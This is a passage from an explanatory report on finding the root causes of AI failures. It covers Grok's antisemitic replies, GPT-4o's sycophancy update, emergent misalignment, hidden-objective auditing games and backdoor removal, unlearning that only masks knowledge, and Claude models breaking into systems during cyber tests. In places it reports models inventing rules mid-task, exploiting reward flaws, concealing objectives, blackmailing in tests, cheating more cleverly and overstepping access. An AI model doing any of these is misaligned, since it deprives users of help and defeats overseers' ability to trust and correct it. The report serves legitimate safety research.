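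xAI used ablation on a far more harmful failure. On 8 July 2025 Grok posted antisemitic replies on the social network X and praised Hitler. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reports that it also called itself "MechaHitler". In a statement reposted on the web page *groks instructies*, xAI blamed an update made at about 11 p.m. Pacific time the day before. It had added a set of old instructions to Grok's input. xAI switched Grok off on X some 16 hours later, and says that no other service using its models was affected.

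The old set contained 11 instructions. According to the part of the statement quoted by Willison (2025), experiments identified three as responsible. The three instructions were not to fear offending people who are politically correct, to reflect the tone of a post, and to reply like a human and keep it engaging. As a result, Grok tended to echo hateful posts in the same thread instead of refusing to respond. xAI deleted the whole set, then simulated the threads that had triggered the worst replies to check that Grok no longer responded that way.

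Removing one line at a time can miss the cause when either of two lines is enough to produce hateful replies, because removing only one changes nothing and both appear harmless. Engineers can guard against this by also adding each line alone to a clean set of instructions. Testing every combination of 11 lines would take 2,048 setups. xAI does not specify which combinations it tried or how often each produced a hateful reply.

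xAI also described the root cause as independent of its language model, which goes further than the evidence. An experiment that holds the model fixed can show that the instructions made a difference. It can't show that the model made none. Another model might have adopted a casual tone under the same instructions and still refused to praise Hitler. To find out, xAI would have had to keep the instructions and change the model.

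### What outsiders could check

The companies responsible wrote all these explanations and published most of them voluntarily, since the legal duties to report cover only serious incidents. Outsiders could check parts of them. Anthropic published the short program that triggers the compiler bug, so anyone with a suitable TPU and the compiler version with the bug could test whether it existed, but couldn't measure how many answers it affected. During the 2026 complaints, users could set the effort back to high and compare the results, or run the same task through direct access to the model.

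The public could also see some of Grok's instructions. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, notes that xAI had changed them a few days before the failure, telling Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims. This change was an obvious possible cause, but xAI did not include it in its list of responsible lines. Outsiders can't determine which explanation is right without the complete input that Grok received on 8 July.

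Users' own records can show when something changed more reliably than why it changed. *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (benvanik, 2026), an analysis written by Claude, examined logs from 6,852 Claude Code sessions. The agent read 6.6 files per edit until 12 February and 2.0 after 8 March. The analysis linked the decline to Anthropic's decision to hide the model's reasoning from users. Anthropic's Boris Cherny, posting as bcherny, replied that hiding the reasoning affected only the display. He named two other changes, the lower default effort and an earlier change, on 9 February, that let the model decide how long to reason.

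Neither side's account fully fits the logs. The decline was under way by mid-February, before the earliest change listed in Anthropic's April report. But the ratio had also fallen from 21.8 to 6.3 in the week before 9 February, so it probably depends partly on the kind of work. In early March, the user also started running many more sessions at once.

Outsiders can find it hard to confirm even that a change has been reversed. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* describes a user who claimed that instructions to be brief were still present after Anthropic had withdrawn its length limit. The user's own countermeasures improved the output. InfoQ takes this as support for Anthropic's diagnosis, but the evidence is weak because the countermeasures targeted five supposed problems at once.

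Statistical tests can work without the company's help if the weights are public. A tester runs the original model, sends the same requests to a provider and compares the two sets of answers. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) reports one such audit, in which a third of the services tested for Meta's Llama models deviated from the published weights. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) found that detection gets harder when only some requests go to a different version. A defect like Anthropic's misrouting would be hard to detect for the same reason.

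Claude's weights are not public, so outsiders can compare it only with itself, on another platform or at another time. The comparison is much easier if a service reveals the probability the model gave each word. Using these probabilities, *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) could detect a single step of further training, but only 23% of the services it could reach through the OpenRouter gateway provided them. Such a test can show that something changed, but not whether the change was in the weights, the hardware or the code.

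It may also be deliberate. In April 2026 Anthropic wrote that it never intentionally degrades its models. In June it launched Claude Fable 5 with hidden restrictions that could alter answers to some questions about language model research, to stop competitors from using it to build rival systems. Infobae's *"Claude no sabotea el trabajo", asegura un ejecutivo de Anthropic* (2026) reports that the company withdrew the restrictions after two days and admitted it should have told users. Anthropic attributed other complaints to excessive caution, in which Claude makes up rules during a long task and keeps following them when they no longer help. Users may not be able to tell a hidden restriction from an overcautious model. Anthropic has since said it will notify users when it blocks or redirects a request, which would let them do so.

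## Finding defects inside a trained model

When the surrounding software works as intended but the learned behaviour is wrong, engineers have to look for the cause in the training data, the training procedure or the weights.

### The flattering GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the company changed the model's standing instructions two days later as a quick fix, then restored the previous version. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

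Before release, the update generally did well in automated evaluations, including those of behaviour, and a small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the quantitative results. None of its release tests measured *sycophancy*, the tendency to please users at the expense of honesty.

OpenAI trains its models partly by *reinforcement learning*, in which the model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and the training procedure makes high-scoring answers more likely. The April update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thinks that this and other changes, including changes to memory and data freshness, together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery. The trial with users probably had the same weakness as the training, because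 OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs-up ratings, and a model that has learned to win approval will score well on those.

Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI did not report removing them one at a time from the finished update, and it called its diagnosis an early assessment. If any two of the three changes were enough to make the model flatter users but one was not, removing them one at a time would have missed the cause, as with Grok's instructions. Adding each one alone to the old version would have missed it too. Engineers would have to train all eight combinations to see the pattern.

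The problem may also have come from the model's standing instructions rather than its new weights. Fortune (2025) reports that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted the instructions during the episode and found differences from those used after the withdrawal. But OpenAI had edited the instructions as an emergency repair, so the differences could be part of the repair. Running the old and new weights with each set of instructions would distinguish the two explanations, though OpenAI could restore the old version without knowing which was right.

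### Tracing an answer to the training data

*Training data attribution* estimates which examples made a particular answer more likely. The basic calculation uses *gradients*. The gradient of a text is a list of numbers, one per weight, that shows how fast the model's error on that text rises as the weight increases. If an example *z* has the gradient *g_z*, one training step of size *η* changes the weights by −*η g_z*. The error on another text *q*, such as the bad answer under investigation, then changes by about

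−*η* (*g_q* · *g_z*)

The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. Suppose a model has only two weights and the bad answer has the gradient (2, 1). An example with the gradient (3, −1) gives a product of 5, so a step of size 0.01 lowers the error on the bad answer by 0.05 and makes that answer more likely. An example with the gradient (−1, 2) gives zero and has no effect.

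*Influence functions* estimate how a trained model's answer would differ if the model had been trained without a particular example. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae et al., 2023) applied them to models with up to 52 billion weights. For the answers studied, the most influential 1% of training passages accounted for between 12% and 52% of the total influence. Most answers therefore had no single document responsible for them that a developer could delete.

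The result is a ranked list of training examples that may have caused the failure. Each example's influence score estimates how retraining without it would change the model's behavior, but the estimate can be poor and does not replace actually retraining the model. The method also requires the weights and the training data, which outsiders rarely have.

### Comparing versions of the model

Developers save copies of a model, called *checkpoints*, during training. Engineers can send the same requests to different checkpoints and count how often the failure appears. Half-splitting needs six comparisons to search 64 checkpoints, provided that the failure persists once it has appeared. If the failure is rare, though, each comparison requires many answers. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a continuous version of this check. During reinforcement learning, the company tracks signs of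 misbehaviour from step to step and uses them to investigate how training contributes to the misbehaviour.

In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues compared a model's answers before and after training and detected a change that nobody could have found by reading the training data. They instructed a model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. After filtering the sequences, they used them to train another copy of the same model. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal in 12% of answers before this training and in more than 60% afterwards. Training on numbers from a model without the owl instruction produced no such rise.

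If two checkpoints differ only by one training stage, that stage caused the change. But a stage may introduce new data, new reward signals and new settings at once, as the GPT-4o update did. The control group in the owl experiment narrowed down the cause further because it differed only in the source of the numbers.

### Changing features inside the model

While a model processes text, it calculates intermediate numbers called *activations*, many of which come from units called *neurons*. Researchers look for *features*, patterns of activation that correspond to a recognisable subject or style. A *sparse autoencoder* is a second model that learns to express the activations as a combination of a few features from a very long list.

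In 2025, OpenAI used such features to investigate *emergent misalignment*, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model behave badly in unrelated situations. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues describe the work in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025):

1. They trained GPT-4o on wrong advice in a single field, such as health or car repair, until it gave harmful answers to unrelated questions.
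2. They compared about 2.1 million features before and after this training and selected the 1,000 whose activation had risen most.
3. They added these features to the original model's activations, or subtracted them from the retrained model's, and scored the answers.

One feature was most active on quotations from morally dubious characters. Adding it made the original model's answers harmful, and subtracting it made the retrained model's answers better. The feature was already more active when only 5% of the training advice was wrong, even though the model still scored zero on the standard test for harmful answers.

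Step 2 found only a correlation, because many features could rise as a side effect of the training. The experiment in step 3 showed that this feature affects the answers. It did not show why wrong advice had strengthened the feature, and it did not rule out other ways for the model to produce a harmful answer. A readable label is weaker evidence still, because sparse autoencoders can produce plausible-looking features even from a network with random weights.

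Altering activations can also fail. In *Ghost Hunt*, Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried to switch off *backdoors* in 16 models. A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger. Pushing the activations along a direction that earlier research had linked to backdoored models worked no better than pushing them along random directions. A direction calculated from the trigger worked better, but someone investigating an unfamiliar model would not know the trigger. The team also found that multiple-choice tests could miss damage to the model's written answers. Anyone who alters a feature therefore needs to compare the effect with that of random directions and check that the model still writes normally.

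### Retraining without the suspected cause

The most direct test is to retrain the model without the suspected cause and keep everything else the same. Betley, Tan and colleagues did this in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), which OpenAI's feature experiments followed up. They trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which it wrote insecure code without warning the user. The resulting model gave harmful answers to about 20% of a selected set of unrelated questions, while the original model gave almost none.

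To test whether the insecure code caused the harmful answers, the team trained another copy of the model on the same code but changed the requests, so that users asked for insecure code for a computer security class. The harmful answers almost disappeared. Insecure code alone was therefore not enough to cause the problem; the model also had to supply it to people who had not asked for it.

Each version needs several training runs because chance affects the result. Fully retraining a large model is usually too expensive, so engineers repeat only the last stage or use a smaller model. A cause confirmed in a small model may not matter in a large one.

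| Method | What engineers change | What the result supports |
|---|---|---|
| Data attribution | Nothing | Correlation: a list of suspected examples |
| Comparing checkpoints | A whole training stage | The stage caused the failure, if nothing else differed |
| Observing features | Nothing | Correlation: features that accompany the failure |
| Altering features | Activations while the model answers | The feature affects the behaviour |
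| Retraining without the suspect | One element of training | The element caused the failure in that training set-up |

### Searching for planted defects

When a failure arises naturally, researchers have no known cause to check a diagnosis against. They therefore plant a defect in a model and ask others to find it.

Anthropic organised such a game in 2025. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues describe it in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They first trained a model on texts about 52 invented flaws in the scoring of AI answers, for example that recipes containing chocolate score higher. They then trained it to exploit 47 of these flaws, and it went on to exploit the other five as well. Further training taught it not to reveal this aim. Four teams had three days to find out what was wrong:

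| Teams | Access | Found the hidden objective |
|---|---|---|
| Three | Weights, training data and unlimited requests | All three |
| One | Requests only | No |

The successful teams used internal features, searches of the training data and requests designed to bypass the model's usual behaviour. The result suggests outsiders who can only send requests are at a serious disadvantage. But we can't tell from the game whether access to the weights or the data mattered more, because each team had both or neither. The sample is also small, and three successes in three attempts are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true success rate as low as 37%.

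Later in 2025, Anthropic gave the same model to an AI agent that had no access to the training data. The agent identified the hidden objective in 13% of its investigations. The success rate rose to 42% when another agent combined the findings of many parallel investigations.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri and colleagues, 2026) broadened the test to 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as deferring to users' opinions or being secretly loyal to a country. The models deny the behaviour when asked. An investigating agent did best with tools that used other models to write varied requests for the suspect model. Tools for examining a model's internals could help, but some that performed well alone did not help the agent, which had to decide when to use them and how to interpret their output.

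Newer tools translate activations into ordinary language. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) trains one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from that description. Training rewards both copies for accurate reconstruction. On an automated benchmark with a deliberately misaligned model, agents with this tool did better than agents without it and could succeed without the training data. Anthropic also used the tool to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release and found cases in which the model had internally represented the situation as a test without mentioning this in its text. The training does not directly reward truthful descriptions, so the team checked its findings by other methods.

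### Why planted defects are an imperfect test

A planted defect may be easier to find than a natural one because developers usually create it with brief, narrow training. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas et al., 2025) found signs of such training in a model's activations even while the model processed unrelated text. Mixing ordinary text into the training data largely removed these signs. A natural defect that develops over months of varied training may leave no such signs. Players of an auditing game also know that there is something to find, so they don't have to decide when to stop looking.

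Planted defects can also be harder to find than natural ones, because experimenters often train the model to hide them. GPT-4o's flattery, by contrast, was visible to anyone who used it. AuditBench's results depend heavily on how the defect was planted. Behaviours learned from written descriptions were easier to find than those learned from demonstrations, and training the model more strongly not to confess made the search harder. A success rate on such a benchmark is therefore useful for comparing tools, but it does not measure the chance of finding an unknown defect in a commercial model.

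### Which agent failed, and at which step?

Many AI products now combine several agents, for example one that plans, one that searches the web and one that writes code. When a task fails, the log may contain dozens of steps, and an early mistake can make later steps look wrong.

Zhang, Yin and colleagues published the first benchmark for this problem, with failure logs from 127 multi-agent systems, in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025). In each log, people marked the *decisive error*, the earliest step whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. Zhang's team then tested how well a language model could find that step by reading the whole log at once, going through it step by step, or repeatedly halving it to narrow the search. The best method for identifying the responsible agent was right in 53.5% of cases, and the best for identifying the step was right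 in only 14.2%.

*Abduct, Act, Predict* (2025) has a model propose a hidden cause, describe the smallest correction and predict how the task would then have continued. This raised accuracy in locating the decisive step from 16.7% to 47.5% on the logs from automatically built systems, and from 12.1% to 29.3% on the longer logs from hand-designed systems. Microsoft's *AgentRx* (2026) converts the rules for each tool and task into checks and applies them to every step, so an investigator can see which rule a step broke. On its own benchmark of 115 failed runs, it improved accuracy in locating the decisive step by 23.6% over ordinary prompting.

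Even the better of these methods name the wrong step in a large share of cases, so engineers can use them to decide where to look first but not to assign blame. The labels used to score the methods are also partly a matter of judgement, because people decided which correction would have saved the task, usually without rerunning it to check. With complete records of an agent's actions, engineers can restart the run from the suspect step, with and without the correction. Results vary by chance, so they have to repeat both versions. If the correction raises the success rate from 20% to 60%, about 23 reruns of each version give an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

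Even the right step is only where the failure became decisive, and engineers still have to find the system or contextual factor behind it.

### How readable are single neurons?

Researchers turned to features partly because single neurons seemed to mix unrelated things. For example, one neuron in a well-known image model responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, a company that studies the insides of AI models, had helped spread the view that neurons mix unrelated things, but in October 2026 he argued that this one responds to a pointed shape that cats' faces and the fronts of cars share.

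In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of "neuron poles" (the positive or negative range of a neuron's activation) have one main job in Qwen3-32B, a language model with public weights. Another 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. He cautions that these figures depend on how many weak activations one counts and on what counts as one job. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that in 2023 Cammarata could interpret only 1.7% of the neurons in an older model, GPT-2 XL, but now finds one main meaning in about 70% of a random sample of 500. The sampling error, about four percentage points, matters much less than the definition of a main meaning. In *I Can See Everything*, thezvi objects that the 1.7% and 90% figures are not directly comparable.

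Other researchers reached compatible results. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that neurons describe a model's calculations as sparsely as sparse autoencoder features do. They used neurons to locate the parts of a model that cause a given behaviour. Goodfire's technical paper *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) reports that neurons are sparse, that people can describe them concisely and that their activity is predictable.

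In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (Anthropic, 2026) looked at what each neuron contributes to the output as well as what activates it. They tested their explanations by switching neurons off. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. One neuron in a Llama model contributes the name "John" both in text about a password-cracking program and in text about the author of the fourth Gospel. The texts that activate it would seem unrelated, although its contribution is always the same.

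These results matter to an investigator because neurons are part of the model itself, whereas a sparse autoencoder is an approximation that can introduce its own errors. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) compared each neuron of a retrained model with the same neuron in the original, which helped an auditor find planted behaviours.

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks Goodfire's definition of a single meaning is too loose. He called the work "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*. He also worries that nobody can guarantee a complete picture, since harmless-looking neurons could do something harmful in combination. GPT-2 XL has 307,200 neurons, which form about 47 billion pairs, before counting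 larger groups. Shone and Dunlap's own results also suggest that combinations matter, because they usually had to change many neurons before a model got a fact wrong.

The two sides are partly answering different questions. Readable neurons make it easier to explain a known failure, because investigators can work backwards from the bad answer. Readable neurons are much less useful for showing that a model has no other defects.

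### When retraining moves the problem

Engineers usually correct a learned defect with more training. The same weights affect many behaviours, so the correction can change others. *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* (2024) identified about 5% of neurons in several models as especially important for safe answers. Transferring only these neurons' activations from a safety-trained model restored more than 90% of that model's safety performance. The neurons overlapped heavily with those important for helpfulness, but the two behaviours needed different activation patterns, so training that strengthens one can weaken the other.

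Emergent misalignment is an extreme side effect of training, in which training on one kind of bad example changes a model's answers to unrelated questions. Training on good examples can reverse the effect. In OpenAI's experiments, about 120 were enough to make a misaligned model's answers acceptable again.

A rapid improvement like this needs checking, because training can hide a behaviour without removing its cause. Shone and Dunlap examined 23 public models that developers had retrained to forget knowledge useful for cyberattacks. On the standard test of 1,987 multiple-choice questions, the models' accuracy had fallen towards chance. The researchers then compared the probabilities each model gave to the full text of every possible answer. In 14 of the 23 models, the correct answer still had the highest probability for most of the questions the original model had answered correctly, as Infobae's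 *Anthropic halló que 14 de 23 modelos de IA conservan conocimiento* (2026) reports.

In models altered by the methods that scored best on the standard test, certain neurons became 20 to 100 times more active on text about cybersecurity and added noise that disrupted the answer. Restoring a small group of altered neurons brought back the lost answers in some models, while restoring randomly chosen neurons did almost nothing. This is good evidence that the neurons in the small group suppressed the answers. The study did not test whether the models could help someone carry out an attack.

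Penalties can backfire here, as they can with reasoning traces. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, warns that models penalised for cheating sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. A drop in detected cheating could therefore mean that the fix worked or that the detector now misses the cheating.

Engineers therefore have to test the corrected behaviour in unfamiliar situations and repeat their other tests. In one simulated company, Claude Opus 4 attempted blackmail in 96 of 100 runs. After Anthropic changed its training, several later models never did so in the original test, according to Exame's *IAs ameaçaram humanos e sabotaram tarefas em testes; entenda os casos* (2026). Anthropic acknowledged that the models' knowledge of the test might have influenced the result and that they could behave differently in other situations. As with the ablation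 of instructions, some apparent changes in a broad set of tests will be due to chance, so engineers need to confirm them with new tests.

### From known failures to unknown ones

Some failures require both a defect in the model and a mistake outside it. In 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into other organisations' computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected the models to the internet. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents the company had found by then, and a separate one at the UK AI Security Institute, to poor operational security and two learned tendencies: motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. Correcting the configuration removes the immediate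 danger but leaves the tendencies, which could cause harm elsewhere.

The company's extent of condition review shows how easily a search can be too narrow. It first examined about 141,000 test transcripts and found three incidents, but it missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth, from January 2026. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a wider search of about 481 million transcripts. Software flagged 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed them. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. This is reassuring, but four known cases are too few to measure how many the search would miss, and Claude may overlook errors that other Claude models tend to make.

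Demand for such investigations is growing. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team has shifted from trying to understand models completely to more immediate work, including finding the root causes of unwanted behaviour. One reason is that reasoning traces are becoming less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

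Models can also behave differently in tests than in use. OpenAI found that models that often reasoned about the test itself respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Models that did better in the tests still tended to do better in use, so the tests were still useful for comparing them.

In its August 2026 *Risk Report*, Anthropic argues that serious unknown defects in its current models are unlikely. It bases this claim on experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately harmful training, the training the current models received, and an assessment of their behaviour. It acknowledges, among other limitations, that models may recognise tests more often than it believes, and that some misalignment may appear only in situations nobody has examined.

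In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) of METR, which evaluates advanced AI models, agreed that the risk of catastrophic harm was low. This was their best guess, based mainly on the limits of the models' abilities and less on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They judged the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples left out of the public version, they thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

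METR's review worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and did not search the models for defects. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, though METR states that the company removed nothing and that the conclusions did not change. A low risk estimate that depends on a model's limited abilities also has to be revised whenever a more capable model appears, even if nobody has found a new defect.
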